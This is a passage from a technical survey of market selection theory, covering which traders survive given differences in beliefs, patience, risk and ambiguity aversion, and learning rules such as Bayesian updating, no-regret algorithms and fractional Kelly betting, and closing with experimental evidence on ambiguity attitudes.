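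The new term appears because people in a growing economy expect to be richer later. As consumption rises, marginal utility falls twice as fast for a trader with a γ of 2 as for one with a γ of 1. The first trader therefore cares less about additional future consumption and sells some of it to the second in return for more today. If the economy shrinks, g is negative and the trader with the higher γ gains. The effect depends on how willing each trader is to move consumption through time. Blume and Easley warn against interpreting it as an effect of risk aversion, because it would also occur in an economy with no uncertainty.

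The effect of γ can be as large as that of a serious error in beliefs. With growth of 2 percent a year, lowering γ by one adds 0.02 to a trader's index. That almost cancels the 0.0201 a trader loses by believing a probability is 0.5 when it is 0.6.

Growth can also reverse Condie's result. In the harvest economy, a maxmin trader whose probabilities run from 0.4 to 0.6 loses at most about 0.020 per period on average. If that economy grew by 3 percent per period and he had a γ of 1, he would outlast an accurate expected-utility trader with a γ of 2, in the sense that the accurate trader's share of consumption would shrink by about 0.5 percent per period. The amount the accurate trader consumed would still grow by about 2.5 percent per period.

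Yan (2008), in *Natural Selection in Financial Markets*, also derives an index from accuracy, patience and relative risk aversion. His index has the opposite sign, so the investor with the lowest value survives. Investors with wrong beliefs do not survive if everyone has the same preferences, but even a slight difference in preferences can let one of them dominate.

Yan's result is compatible with that of Kogan and colleagues, who found that the selection hypothesis holds whenever relative risk aversion is bounded. The two seem to conflict because Yan's investors each have a constant coefficient and so meet that condition. But Kogan and colleagues isolate the effect of beliefs by comparing traders with the same preferences. The growth term is then equal for everyone and cancels out, as it does in Yan's model when he gives all investors the same preferences. The remaining dispute is whether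 the hypothesis requires accurate traders to win against all other traders or only those who share their preferences.

The bound on relative risk aversion still matters when preferences are identical. Suppose two traders have the utility function −e^(−ac), for which relative risk aversion rises in proportion to consumption, c. One correctly believes that A has a probability of 0.6, and the other believes it is 0.5. The log of the ratio of their marginal utilities is a times the gap between their consumption levels. This log rises by about 0.020 per period, so the gap grows linearly. If the economy grows exponentially, and by the same amount in either state, the gap becomes trivial relative to total consumption, and each trader ends up consuming half the total. The price of the A security stays near 0.55 forever, regardless of the traders' initial wealth.

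Muraviev (2012), in *Market Selection with Learning and Catching Up with the Joneses*, extends Yan's model to investors who measure their consumption against a standard of living that rises with the economy. When γ is above one, a rising standard makes marginal utility fall more slowly. An investor whose γ is 3 and whose standard rises half as fast as the economy behaves in the long run as though his γ were 2. In a growing economy where everyone has the same γ, above one, the investor with the strongest habit therefore survives.

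Muraviev also lets investors misjudge how informative a public signal about growth is. An investor who dismisses a useful signal as noise can outlast one who trusts it far too much. Among investors who all err in the same direction, the one closest to the truth outlasts the rest, but this need not hold when some overrate the signal and others underrate it.

### How slowly selection works

Even where selection favors accurate investors, Yan's calibration indicates that it works extremely slowly. A calculation for a similar economy helps explain why. Suppose annual consumption growth has a volatility of 3 percent, and an investor overestimates its average by half a percentage point. The relative entropy of his beliefs is

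½ × (0.005/0.03)² ≈ 0.014 per year.

With logarithmic utility, his wealth relative to an accurate investor's halves in about 50 years and falls by a factor of 100 in about 330 years. With a γ of 3, these declines take about 150 and 1,000 years.

Trading more often would not speed up selection here. Frequent bets speed it up when each one depends on a new draw, but investors can learn an average growth rate only from a long span of years, no matter how many times a day they observe the economy. A statistician would need about 140 years of data to reject this investor's estimate at the usual 5 percent level. Selection and learning are both slow here because evidence against the mistaken belief accumulates slowly.

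Fedyk, Heyerdahl-Larsen and Walden (*Market Selection and Welfare in a Multi-asset Economy*, 2013) include many assets and reach a very different conclusion. In their calibration, an investor who misjudges expected returns by 20 percent loses almost 95 percent of his consumption and wealth in about 25 years. Errors about independent assets add up, so if the investor in the calculation above made equally serious mistakes about ten independent sources of risk, he would lose 0.14 per year. With logarithmic utility, his relative wealth would then fall by a factor of 100 in about 33 years.

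The two findings therefore concern different mistakes. A trader who is wrong about the growth of the whole economy makes one bet that takes generations to settle, while one who picks individual stocks badly makes many bets and can lose his money within a working lifetime. The same distinction matters for an ambiguity-averse trader, who may distrust one broad forecast or the odds on every asset he considers.

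### Saving, risk premiums and speculation

In the models so far, a single number, γ, describes both how much a trader dislikes risk and how reluctant he is to shift consumption between periods. Recursive preferences use γ only for risk and add the elasticity of intertemporal substitution, ψ, which measures how strongly a trader postpones consumption when the return on saving rises. Ordinary expected utility is the special case ψ = 1/γ.

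In 2020, Jaroslav Borovička analyzed two traders who have the same recursive preferences but disagree about the economy's growth. He distinguished three ways a trader's belief affects his wealth. An optimist holds more of the risky asset and so earns more of its risk premium. Betting on his belief makes a trader's wealth more volatile, which reduces its long-run growth. A trader who expects high returns on his investments also changes how much he saves.

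To find out who survives, one can ask how each trader fares when he is nearly ruined and the other sets prices. A trader whose share then tends to recover does not vanish. Suppose the nearly ruined trader overestimates annual growth by ε, the volatility of growth is σ, and his rival has correct beliefs. Let u = ε/σ. The average growth of his log-wealth relative to his rival's is the sum of

ε, from the risk premium,

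−ε/γ − u²/(2γ²), from volatility,

(ψ − 1) × (ε + u²/(2γ)), from saving.

The table applies these formulas with a γ of 3, a volatility of 3 percent and an error of half a percentage point in either direction. The entries are percentages per year.

| Trader | ψ | Risk premium | Volatility | Saving | Net |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Optimist | 1/3 | +0.50 | −0.32 | −0.64 | −0.46 |
| Optimist | 1 | +0.50 | −0.32 | 0 | +0.18 |
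| Optimist | 1.5 | +0.50 | −0.32 | +0.48 | +0.66 |
| Pessimist | 1.5 | −0.50 | +0.01 | −0.02 | −0.51 |

The first row is ordinary expected utility, where the optimist does not survive, as Yan's result implies. With higher values of ψ, both traders survive because each recovers when he becomes poor. When ψ is 1.5 and the optimist owns nearly everything, the accurate trader gains about 0.42 percent a year. If the optimist's error were only 0.2 of a percentage point, the accurate trader's share of wealth would shrink even when he was poor, and the optimist would eventually own nearly everything.

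The pessimist in the table vanishes because he gives up the risk premium, but a more extreme pessimist may survive. He expects such large profits from betting against growth that he saves a great deal to fund those bets, and if ψ is above 1 + 1/γ, his saving can outweigh his losses. If ψ is 2, this happens when he underestimates growth by more than about 1.35 percentage points.

Borovička found that traders with different beliefs can coexist for a broad range of plausible parameters when γ is greater than 1/ψ. How often they coexist in practice depends on ψ, and economists still disagree about whether it is above or below one. A trader in his model can survive poor bets by saving more, as Guerdjikova and Sciubba's ambiguity-averse trader does. But Borovička's optimist may also survive without extra saving, as the row with a ψ of 1 shows, because he collects a premium for holding risk.

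A taste for safety can instead reduce a trader's wealth. Easley and Yang use recursive preferences to study loss-averse investors, who dislike a loss more than they enjoy an equal gain. If these investors are otherwise like their rivals, they lose wealth because they withdraw from the stock market. If they also differ in patience or in ψ, they can survive and affect prices in the long run. Like the maxmin trader who insures himself against bad harvests, the investors who decline give up a premium but take no large losing bets.

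When traders cannot adjust their saving, the most profitable belief depends on their risk aversion, γ. *The Dynamics of Leverage and the Belief Distribution of Wealth* (Datta and Sethi, 2023) models investors who divide their wealth each period between risky bonds and cash. Wealth moves to overly pessimistic investors if investors are risk-neutral or only slightly risk-averse, and to overly optimistic ones if γ is above one.

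Suppose a security costs 0.5 and pays one unit with probability 0.6, while the opposite security also costs 0.5. Wealth grows fastest for an investor who puts 60 percent of it into the first security, as the Kelly rule prescribes. An investor with accurate beliefs and a γ of 2 is too cautious and puts in only 55 percent. He would put in 60 percent only if he believed the probability was 0.69. An investor with a γ of one half takes too much risk if his beliefs are accurate, and his wealth grows fastest if he believes the probability is 0.55. Datta and Sethi point out that such investors would become poorer if they learned from data and their beliefs became more accurate.

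Their result shows how much Sandroni's theorem depends on saving. If saving cannot make up for a portfolio that grows too slowly, an error in beliefs can, which gives a maxmin trader another way to prosper. If his γ is below one, acting on the worst case may offset his appetite for risk, but if it is above one, doing so makes his already cautious portfolio more cautious.

### Unequal access to markets

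Some traders may be unable to use every security a market offers. *Market selection with differential financial constraints* (Guerdjikova and Quiggin, 2019) studies selection among traders whose constraints differ. Such constraints may harm accurate traders or protect mistaken ones, depending on what they rule out.

An accurate trader in the harvest economy can fall behind if he may hold only safe assets. If he has logarithmic utility, no income apart from his investments, and an unconstrained rival who owns nearly everything else, his wealth falls behind by about 0.004 per period. The fully insured maxmin trader who looks one period ahead falls behind at exactly the same rate, but he avoids the harvest risk by choice, while the constrained trader would like to share it and earn the premium. An observer who saw only a shrinking, perfectly safe portfolio could not tell whether its owner was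 averse to ambiguity or barred from holding risky assets.

Limits on borrowing protect traders from their own errors. In complete markets, a trader's consumption can shrink to zero because he can sell claims on all his future income. Suppose instead that nobody may promise more than half of his next harvest. Bad bets could keep a trader poor indefinitely, but traders with accurate beliefs could not take more than half of any harvest. He would always have something to consume, and his beliefs could go on affecting prices.

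Access to information can also be unequal. Blume and Easley report that Sciubba found in 2005 that uninformed traders do not vanish if informed traders have to pay for their information, because the uninformed learn part of it free from prices. If prices revealed everything, the informed would have no advantage to offset what they paid. George Mailath and Sandroni found in 2003 that a trader's survival depends on both the quality of his information and the amount of noise in the economy.

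### When attitudes spread by imitation

Most selection models follow the wealth of traders who live forever. Eichberger and Guerdjikova instead follow the number of investors with each attitude to ambiguity. These investors live for two periods and choose between a safe bond and a risky asset. They form expectations from past dividends and prices, and they are neutral toward risk but not toward ambiguity. Optimists give more weight to the best case the data allow, pessimists give more weight to the worst, and Bayesians use a single probability. Each new generation tends to copy the attitudes that paid best in the previous one.

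The results depend on how much past data investors use and whether ambiguity persists. In the final version, published in 2018, Eichberger and Guerdjikova find that only pessimists survive if investors remember all past data and the remaining ambiguity is small but positive. The pessimists then set the price, which stays below the asset's fundamental value.

Imitation favors pessimists because an attitude's following compounds over time. Suppose the bond returns 1 and the risky asset returns 1.2 or 0.8 with equal probability, so their average returns are the same. If followings grow in proportion to returns, one good and one bad period multiply the risky asset's following by 1.2 × 0.8, or 0.96, while the bond's following stays the same. Caution therefore spreads when the risky asset sells at its fundamental value. Larger ambiguity would lower the price further and raise the risky asset's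 return, which may be why the result requires ambiguity to be small.

The outcome changes if investors remember only the latest period. Eichberger and Guerdjikova find that a market of optimists and pessimists then goes through cycles, becoming optimistic because of a run of high dividends and pessimistic because of a run of low ones. If Bayesians are present, the cycles stop after a finite time and Bayesians set the price in every period. Optimists or pessimists may still survive, and the average price remains below the fundamental value.

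This is one of the few models in which pessimism about ambiguity prevails without higher saving. Eichberger and Guerdjikova note that their main survival result also holds when dividends take only two values, which makes the market complete, so the result does not depend on missing markets. It differs from Condie's because traders live short lives and imitate others, and because survival here means that an attitude stays common, whether or not the people who hold it gain wealth from one another. The result applies most to markets in which fund managers or savers copy successful strategies, and less to a fixed group of traders who reinvest their own profits.

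### Is the complete market a useful benchmark?

Defenders of the selection hypothesis can treat all these cases as departures from a benchmark. Blume and Easley present their theorem this way, stressing that it depends on complete markets, bounded resources and equal discount factors. On this view, anyone who claims that mistaken or cautious traders survive has to say which condition fails.

The defenders can also point out that the departures do not support a rival prediction. In Blume and Easley's incomplete market, optimists gain if γ is below one and pessimists gain if it is above one. In Datta and Sethi's economy, the pattern is reversed. Nobody could predict from such results whether ambiguity-averse traders in general will survive.

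The benchmark describes some real markets better than others. By combining options on a large share index at many different strike prices, investors can come close to an Arrow security on the level of the index a few months ahead. If a professional misjudges the index's volatility, others can therefore bet against that specific error. Most households, by contrast, cannot sell their future earnings, which are often their largest asset, and can rarely insure themselves against the decline of their occupation. Bankruptcy law also limits how much of their future earnings they can lose. They also cannot easily bet on economic growth several decades from now, although disagreements about distant growth are among those that selection resolves most slowly.

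The other conditions are just as doubtful, because economies grow and people differ in patience and in γ. These differences can easily outweigh the penalty for error. In the earlier example, an investor who misjudges growth by half a percentage point incurs a penalty of 0.014 per year, while a difference of one in γ amounts to 0.02 per year in an economy that grows by 2 percent. The benchmark is most reliable for people who make many bets in liquid markets against well-financed rivals. It gives little reason to expect that a cautious household with a salary and a savings account will lose its wealth to people who know the true probabilities.

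## Whether traders can learn the odds, and what caution is worth when they cannot

Most theorems in which ambiguity-averse traders die out assume that another trader knows the true probabilities or learns them. Condie's maxmin trader dies out when a rival knows the odds of a good harvest, but outlasts a rival who sticks to a wrong estimate. The argument for holding precise beliefs therefore depends on whether traders can learn accurate ones, and how quickly.

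Economists usually assume that a trader learns by applying Bayes' rule to a list of models. Computer scientists have designed investment algorithms that assume no model of the world. A no-regret learner adjusts his investments in response to results, and his performance guarantee holds for any sequence of states, even if an opponent chooses the sequence to hurt him. In *Markets with Heterogeneous Agents*, Easley, Kolumbus and Tardos (2025) worked out which kind of learner keeps his wealth when both trade in the same market.

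### Regret and survival

Their market has a complete set of Arrow securities, and the states are independent draws from a fixed distribution. Traders reinvest everything and want their wealth to grow as fast as possible. A trader's regret is the log-wealth by which he falls short of the best fixed investment rule chosen in hindsight. If αᵢₜ(s) is the fraction of his wealth that trader i puts into the security for state s in period t, his regret after T periods is

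Rᵢ(T) = max over α of Σₜ log α(sₜ) − Σₜ log αᵢₜ(sₜ).

The first sum is the same for everyone, so it cancels when two traders are compared:

log [ wᵢ(T)/wⱼ(T) ] = Rⱼ(T) − Rᵢ(T) + log [ wᵢ(0)/wⱼ(0) ].

This equation holds exactly at every date, so a trader survives if and only if his regret stays within a constant of every rival's.

A trader with low regret can therefore still fail to survive. "No-regret" means only that average regret per period shrinks to zero. A learner whose total regret is log T has an average regret of about 0.000014 per period after a million periods, but a rival who started with the same wealth and had zero regret would be a million times richer. If two learners both have regret that grows in proportion to log T, the one with the larger multiple is eventually driven out.

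A trader who knows the true probabilities has some regret too, because the best rule in hindsight fits the frequencies that actually occurred. Easley and colleagues calculate that his expected regret is about (S − 1)/2, where S is the number of states, however long the market runs. With two states, that is about one half. Any trader whose regret keeps growing will eventually vanish in a market that includes him.

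The result depends on wealth compounding. Easley and colleagues point out that in auctions or online retail, where one period's profit may not limit the next period's business, a slow learner can keep earning money without facing extinction.

### When the list contains the truth

A Bayesian's wealth grows as if he had split his money among several managers at the start, each betting on a different model, in proportion to the weight he gave that model. If the manager with the true model received half of the money, the Bayesian always has at least half of what he would have had by knowing the truth. More generally, putting a weight of λ on the true model lowers his log-wealth by at most log(1/λ), however long he trades. A Bayesian with a finite list of models that includes the truth therefore survives against anyone, and he drives out a learner whose regret grows logarithmically with time.

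Suppose the true probability of state A is 0.6. One Bayesian gives equal weight to 0.5 and 0.6, and another gives equal weight to 0.5 and 0.7. A third trader uses Laplace's rule, investing a fraction (k + 1)/(t + 2) in the A security if A has occurred k times in t periods. The table shows each trader's wealth as a fraction of what the best fixed rule would earn, assuming A occurs in exactly 60 percent of periods.

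| Periods | Bayesian with 0.5 and 0.6 | Laplace's rule | Bayesian with 0.5 and 0.7 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.91 | 0.36 | 0.81 |
| 100 | 0.57 | 0.12 | 0.12 |
| 1,000 | 0.50 | 0.039 | 0.000000001 |
| 10,000 | 0.50 | 0.012 | practically nothing |

Laplace's rule has logarithmic regret, so a trader who uses it keeps losing wealth relative to a Bayesian whose short list of candidate probabilities includes the true one, 0.6. This happens even though the rule's estimates keep converging on the truth.

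The same rule describes a Bayesian who starts by treating every probability between zero and one as equally likely. Easley and colleagues note that exponential weights, a standard no-regret algorithm, can be understood in this way. The traders in the table therefore differ in how many possibilities they allow for and whether the truth is among them. This extends the earlier result about Bayesians who learn the truth but vanish because they had more to estimate.

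In the paper's simulations, the true probability is 0.7. Some traders learn with an algorithm called UCB, which bets on one model from a list each period, favoring models that have done well or that it has rarely tried. When a Bayesian and a UCB learner both considered 0.6, 0.7 and 0.8, the Bayesian drove the UCB learner out of the market. When two Bayesians considered those models and one also considered 0.5, both survived. Each started with equal weights on its models, so the Bayesian with three models gave the truth a weight of one third and the one with four gave it one quarter. Their wealth therefore settles at a ratio of four to three.

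### When the list omits the truth

The Bayesian who considers 0.5 and 0.7 makes forecasts that follow the same path as prices in the earlier market, where two traders held those beliefs. His forecasts start at the correct 0.6 and move to 0.5, where he loses 0.020 per period. Easley and colleagues prove that any Bayesian whose list omits the truth likewise has regret that grows linearly, and vanishes against any no-regret learner.

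This does not contradict Joseph Doob's 1949 theorem that a Bayesian learns the truth with probability one, because that probability comes from the Bayesian's own prior. *Information and Learning in Economic Theory* (2022) explains that the guarantee fails if his prior gives the truth no weight, and that he then becomes certain of the wrong model closest to the truth.

In the table, the mistaken Bayesian is well ahead of Laplace's rule after 10 periods and level with it after 100. He settles quickly on something roughly right while the trader using Laplace's rule is still learning the frequencies. How long the lead lasts depends on the size of his error, ε, and on how fast his rival learns. His regret grows by at least 2ε² per period. Ignoring constants, a rival whose regret after T periods is the square root of T needs about 2,500 periods to catch up if ε is 0.1, and 25 million if ε is 0.01.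 A rival whose regret is log T needs about 280 and 55,000. A slightly mistaken model can therefore be a better choice than a slow-learning algorithm for longer than most markets exist.

One of the simulations ran this contest for a million steps. The Bayesian considered 0.8, 0.9 and 0.3, while the UCB learner considered 0.7, which was the true probability, along with 0.9 and 0.3. During the first 10,000 steps, the Bayesian still held half of the wealth about half of the time. In the second half of the run, the UCB learner held nearly everything nearly all the time. A trader who bet on 0.8 against someone who knew the truth would have fallen behind by a factor of 100 in about 165 periods. The Bayesian lasted longer because the UCB learner kept trying the bad models, and each trial of 0.3 cost it about 0.34 in log-wealth. The simulation illustrates the theorem but is not a fair test of the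 two methods, because only the UCB learner considered the true probability.

Small errors in updating also cause linear regret. Suppose a trader's list contains the truth, but in each period he is equally likely to give slightly too much weight to the new observation or to his previous beliefs. Each error multiplies his old evidence, measured in log odds, by 1 − η or 1 + η, where η is the size of the error. One error of each kind multiplies it by 1 − η², which is less than one. Old evidence therefore fades even though the errors average zero, so his beliefs never settle.

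Easley and colleagues call Bayesian learning very fragile for this reason, but they do not estimate how much the errors cost. If η is 0.1, evidence loses half its weight in about 140 periods, and the trader will often be unsure of the true model. If η is 0.01, this takes about 14,000 periods. In the market above, 14,000 periods of evidence would leave him almost certain of the true model most of the time, so his losses would grow extremely slowly.

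### Hedging between methods

Easley and colleagues propose two hybrids. The first deals with odds that change. Suppose A has a probability of 3/4 for 200 periods and 1/4 afterward, and a Bayesian has both figures on his list. By the time of the change, he has so much evidence for 3/4 that he needs another 200 periods to consider the two figures equally likely again. Until then, he loses 0.55 per period relative to a trader who knows about the change. If both stretches are longer, his recovery takes proportionally longer, so a single change can cause linear regret.

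The trader can fix this by adding 1/t² to the weight of every model after the update in period t, then rescaling the weights to sum to one. No model's weight can then fall much below 1/t². In the example, the neglected model still has a weight of about 1 in 40,000 when the odds change, and the trader recovers in about 19 periods. His regret stays constant if the odds never change, and it grows only with log T if they change a few times. The method does not help if none of his models was ever correct.

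For that problem, Easley and colleagues suggest running a no-regret algorithm on paper alongside the Bayesian strategy, and switching to it permanently once the Bayesian strategy has fallen far enough behind. The gap that triggers the switch grows slightly faster than the square root of time, so bad luck rarely causes a needless switch. If the list contains the truth, the probability of switching within T periods is at most 1/T. If it does not, regret is at most about the square root of T, apart from logarithmic factors.

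This guarantee is weak in practice. For the Bayesian who considers 0.5 and 0.7, with a horizon of a million periods, the formula triggers the switch after about 290,000 periods. By then he has fallen behind by about 5,800 in log-wealth. His share was already down to a billionth after 1,000 periods, so the switch comes too late to save anything of practical value.

A simpler hedge does better. Beygelzimer, Langford and Pennock (2012), in *Learning Performance of Prediction Markets with Kelly Bettors*, suggest that a bettor start with half his weight on his own predictions and half on the market's, then let results shift the weights. At worst, he loses half his wealth. If a trader instead splits his money equally between a Bayesian strategy and a no-regret algorithm, and never moves it between them, he always has at least half of what he would have had by putting it all in the better one. His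 regret is at most log 2, or about 0.69, above the smaller of the two strategies' regrets. It stays constant if the Bayesian's list contains the truth and grows logarithmically if it does not.

### Learning more slowly

A trader can also protect himself by distrusting new evidence. Massari (2025), in *Under-reaction*, studies one who moves only part of the way toward the Bayesian answer:

new weights = (1 − a) × old weights + a × Bayesian weights,

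where a lies between zero and one. Massari proves that such a trader never vanishes against a Bayesian with the same models and data, whatever the states turn out to be. If the list omits the truth and some mixture of its models is more accurate than any single one, a trader who updates slowly enough drives the Bayesian out.

With the list of 0.5 and 0.7, for example, a Bayesian who starts from equal weights and sees A raises his weight on 0.7 to 0.583, while a trader with a equal to 0.1 raises it only to 0.508. The data tend to push the second trader's forecast back toward 0.6 whenever it drifts away, so he hovers around the truth, while the Bayesian becomes certain of 0.5. *Non-Bayesian Learning in Misspecified Models* (2025) similarly shows that if the truth is a mixture of the models on the list, a non-Bayesian rule can end up where a Bayesian would if he had considered every mixture.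 Beliefs that never settle on one model are also a sign that the list is wrong.

*Market selection and learning under model misspecification* (Bottazzi, Giachini and Ottaviani, 2023) compares four learning rules and finds no general ranking. Smoothing forecasts, which slows learning, helps if the draws are independent and only the listed probabilities are wrong, but it may not help if the trader has misunderstood the structure of the process.

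Suppose each state repeats with probability 0.8, as in the earlier example of runs, and two traders consider only fixed probabilities of 0.3 and 0.7. A very slow updater forecasts about 0.5 every period and loses 0.193. A trader who starts from equal weights each period and updates only on the latest state forecasts that it will repeat with probability 0.58 and loses 0.109, so here the trader who overreacts drives out the one who underreacts. Bottazzi and colleagues do find rules that survive under any misspecification, but traders who follow them must imitate the most successful traders and need information about everyone in the market.

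### What a partial bet costs

No-regret learners are not ambiguity-averse. They have no preference for known odds, and in this market they invest all their wealth every period. If A has occurred in 90 percent of periods, a no-regret learner bets heavily on A, whereas a maxmin trader may still decline to bet. Both kinds of trader avoid relying entirely on one model, the learners by spreading their weight over several models and the ambiguity-averse traders by betting less or not at all.

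Gamblers and investors have a common way to bet less, known as fractional Kelly. If the price of the A security is q and a trader believes A has probability p, the Kelly rule tells him to risk

(p − q)/(1 − q)

of his wealth on A when p is above q. A fractional bettor risks only a part λ of that amount. Beygelzimer and colleagues show that he then bets exactly like a full Kelly bettor whose belief is

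λp + (1 − λ)q.

Betting half as much is the same as moving one's belief halfway to the market price.

Suppose the price is 0.5 and a trader believes 0.6. Betting at full strength, he risks 20 percent of his wealth, while a half-bettor with the same belief risks 10 percent. The table shows the average change in each trader's log-wealth per period, assuming both traders are too small to affect the price.

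| True probability | Full bettor | Half-bettor | Abstainer |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6 (he is right) | +0.020 | +0.015 | 0 |
| 0.5 (the price is right) | −0.020 | −0.005 | 0 |
| 0.4 (he is wrong about the direction) | −0.061 | −0.025 | 0 |

The half-bettor gets three quarters of the gain when he is right and suffers a quarter of the loss when the price is right. Now suppose the trader makes many separate bets like this one. He is right in a fraction r of them, and the price is right in the rest. His average gain is then approximately

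0.020 × (2λr − λ²).

A trader's average gain per bet is largest when λ, the fraction of the Kelly amount he bets, equals r, the fraction of the time he is right. A trader who is right half the time should therefore bet half the Kelly amount. He then gains about 0.005 per bet, while a trader with the same record who bets the full Kelly amount gains nothing. A trader who bets half the Kelly amount makes money as long as he is right more than a quarter of the time.

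Caution is worth something here, but it does not require ambiguity aversion. An expected-utility trader who trusts his forecast of 0.6 half the time, and otherwise assumes 0.5, would bet as if the probability were 0.55. An ambiguity-averse trader with the same information would bet less and earn a little less. If he bet a quarter of the Kelly amount for 0.6, his average gain would be about 0.0038 instead of 0.005, the same as if he bet three quarters. Larger mistakes do more harm when a trader bets too much, because betting more than twice the best fraction loses money, while betting too little at worst earns nothing.

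Most people probably overrate their own forecasts. Beygelzimer and colleagues cite an online sports prediction contest in which a simple average of all the predictions beat 99.7 percent of the participants. They also prove that in a market of Kelly bettors, the price's total log loss exceeds any trader's by at most log(1/w), where w is that trader's initial share of wealth. If the best forecaster starts with 1 percent of the wealth, the limit is 4.6, however long the market runs. Averaged over a long run, the price therefore predicts almost as well as the best forecaster, and a trader who defers to it loses little. This holds only where the price reflects probability alone, which it does not in the harvest economy.

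Widespread caution makes the price less accurate. Each trader's influence on it is proportional to his wealth times λ, so wealth moves more slowly from bad forecasters to good ones. In a simulation by Beygelzimer and colleagues, 100 traders each bet a fifth of the Kelly amount on an event with a true probability of 0.5. The event's frequency converged toward 0.5 over 150 periods, but the price kept swinging with recent results. It behaved like an average in which a result from 17 periods ago counts half as much as the latest one. Wealth also stayed more evenly spread than it would among full Kelly bettors, which protected the mistaken traders.

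### Ambiguity that outlasts learning

So far, the traders have learned from data whose meaning is clear. Epstein and Schneider's *Learning Under Ambiguity* examines learning from data whose meaning is unclear. In their first example, repeated draws from an unchanging Ellsberg urn reveal its mix of colors, and the ambiguity disappears.

Their next example starts with two urns of four balls each. One holds two black balls and two white ones. The other holds at least one of each color, in an unknown mixture. A fair coin decides the color of a fifth ball added to each urn, and people bet on that color. Before any draw, the chance of black is one half for both urns. If a black ball is then drawn from each, the chance that the fifth ball is black rises to 3/5 for the known urn. For the unknown urn, it could be anything from 4/7 to 2/3, depending on how many of the original four balls are black.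 The new information has created ambiguity about the unknown urn's fifth ball, where there was none before.

If the fifth ball stays the same but the other four may change between draws in a way nobody understands, more data need not help quickly. The person in Epstein and Schneider's model discards explanations that fit the record badly. Unless he is strict about this, his range of probabilities for the fifth ball's color can be wider after 20 draws than after 5. In the long run, he becomes certain of its color, provided black does not come up exactly half the time. But even if he knows the fifth ball is black, the chance of black on the next draw can be anywhere from 0.4 to 0.8. Epstein and Schneider call this lasting uncertainty time-invariant ambiguity, and suggest that it justifies the many models in finance that assume ambiguity never fades.

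He can even be certain about the fifth ball and still be wrong. If black comes up 60 percent of the time, he concludes that the fifth ball is black, but a white fifth ball would produce the same frequency if three of the other four were always black.

Epstein and Schneider apply the model to an investor who chooses between American stocks and safe bonds. With parameters they consider reasonable, the investor holds almost no stocks in the 1970s and enters the market only in the late 1980s. He would have avoided the weak markets of the 1970s but missed much of the strong rise that followed.

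Lanzani's *Dynamic Concern for Misspecification* models an agent whose caution depends on the evidence. The agent fears that none of his models is the true one and hedges against this, but he worries less if one of them has explained the past well. He may end up maximizing expected utility, following the maxmin rule or adopting the multiplier preferences of robust control, depending on how quickly unexplained evidence makes him dissatisfied with his models.

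Condie's theorem applies to the beliefs of Epstein and Schneider's trader. If draws are independent and black comes up 60 percent of the time, his range from 0.4 to 0.8 contains the truth and never narrows. With lasting aggregate risk, the theorem implies that he would vanish in a market that included someone who counted the balls and trusted the frequency. He doesn't trust it because the mechanism might change, and the past record can't rule that out.

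If the mechanism does change, trusting the record can be ruinous. Suppose the price is 0.5 throughout in the earlier example, where the state's probability falls from 3/4 to 1/4 after 200 periods. After another 200 periods, the ordinary Bayesian's log-wealth is about 58 below where it started, while a trader who considered every probability from 1/4 to 3/4 and did not bet has lost nothing. But the Bayesian who kept a small weight on every model also allowed for a change in the odds, and he kept betting and finished roughly 40 ahead.

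## How people behave under ambiguity in experiments and surveys

Whether an ambiguity-averse trader keeps his wealth depends partly on the form his aversion takes. Under lasting aggregate risk, a maxmin trader vanishes against an equally patient trader who knows the true probabilities, while a smooth trader whose aversion is mild and decreasing can take over. Experiments and surveys give some idea which type people resemble. They also show that cautious people can change prices, at least while they have money to trade.

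### How many people follow the maxmin rule?

Berger and Bosetti, in *Ellsberg re-revisited*, tested 189 students at Bocconi University in Milan and 91 people at the 2015 climate summit in Paris, most of them negotiators or representatives of campaign groups. Participants bet on the color of a ball and chose which urn to draw it from. The first urn held 50 red and 50 black balls. In the second, a coin toss decided whether all the balls were red or all were black. For the third, one "expert" claimed that every ball was red and another that every ball was black. The fourth was Ellsberg's urn, which held an unknown mixture of red and black balls.

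About 70 percent of the students preferred the known urn to Ellsberg's. Some economists suspect that such people are bad at combining two layers of odds, and Yoram Halevy reported in 2007 that aversion to ambiguity and trouble with two-stage lotteries often occur together. If these economists are right, experience in a market might cure the aversion. But 71 percent of the students treated the coin-toss urn exactly like the known one, and three quarters of these still reacted to the ambiguity of Ellsberg's urn. Students' responses to the experts' disagreement predicted their attitudes toward Ellsberg's urn much better. Those who treated the disagreement like a fair coin toss had about eight times the odds of being neutral toward Ellsberg's urn. The results in Paris were similar, although more people there had trouble with the coin toss.

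The students also chose between sure amounts of money and a gamble that paid €25 or €4, which put a monetary value on their caution. On average, they valued the gamble at between €11.92 and €13.22 when the odds were known to be even, and at between €10.25 and €11.80 when one expert was certain it would pay €25 and the other was certain it would pay €4.

A maxmin trader who took both experts seriously would value the second gamble at €4. Only two of the 169 students with consistent answers behaved this way, or nine on a looser reading, and Berger and Bosetti reject the maxmin rule. That conclusion is too strong, because a maxmin trader need not consider every probability that someone has claimed. A maxmin student who put the optimistic expert's chance of being right between 0.42 and 0.58 would value the gamble at about €11, as the average student did. The experiment therefore rules out the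 most extreme maxmin traders, but not those with moderate doubts. Condie's theorem covers these traders too, because it applies to small sets of probabilities as well as large ones.

An expected-utility maximizer who thought the optimistic expert had a 0.42 chance of being right would give the same answer. In the urn choices, participants picked their own color, so pessimism about one color cannot explain why they preferred the known urn. In the money gamble, the students could not choose which expert to bet on, and Berger and Bosetti assume that the students found both equally credible.

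### Is people's ambiguity aversion mild enough?

Under Guerdjikova and Sciubba's theorem, a smooth trader with constant or increasing absolute ambiguity aversion vanishes when aggregate risk is ambiguous. Berger and Bosetti estimated the shape of φ from about 80 choices per student, with prizes of up to €35. Absolute ambiguity aversion fell as the stakes rose, while relative ambiguity aversion stayed roughly constant at 0.53. The estimate of relative aversion was 0.62 with a different utility function, and their figures for the €25 gamble alone imply about 0.71.

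These are all below 1, the highest constant coefficient that satisfies the dominance condition. In the earlier example of a plan worth 1 under one model and 2 under another, a trader with a coefficient of 0.53 would gain about 0.026 per period relative to an expected-utility rival.

The evidence that relative aversion is constant is weaker than the summary suggests. Berger and Bosetti fitted a flexible function that lets relative aversion change with the stakes, and the extra term was just short of significance at the 5% level (p = 0.062). If the fitted function is right, relative aversion falls from about 0.6 to 0.5 over the range of prizes, which would still satisfy the condition.

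A more serious difficulty is that the theorem applies φ to the value of everything the trader will ever consume, while Berger and Bosetti apply it to a single prize and assume that the student owns nothing else. They acknowledge that if students have other wealth, the same choices imply greater risk aversion.

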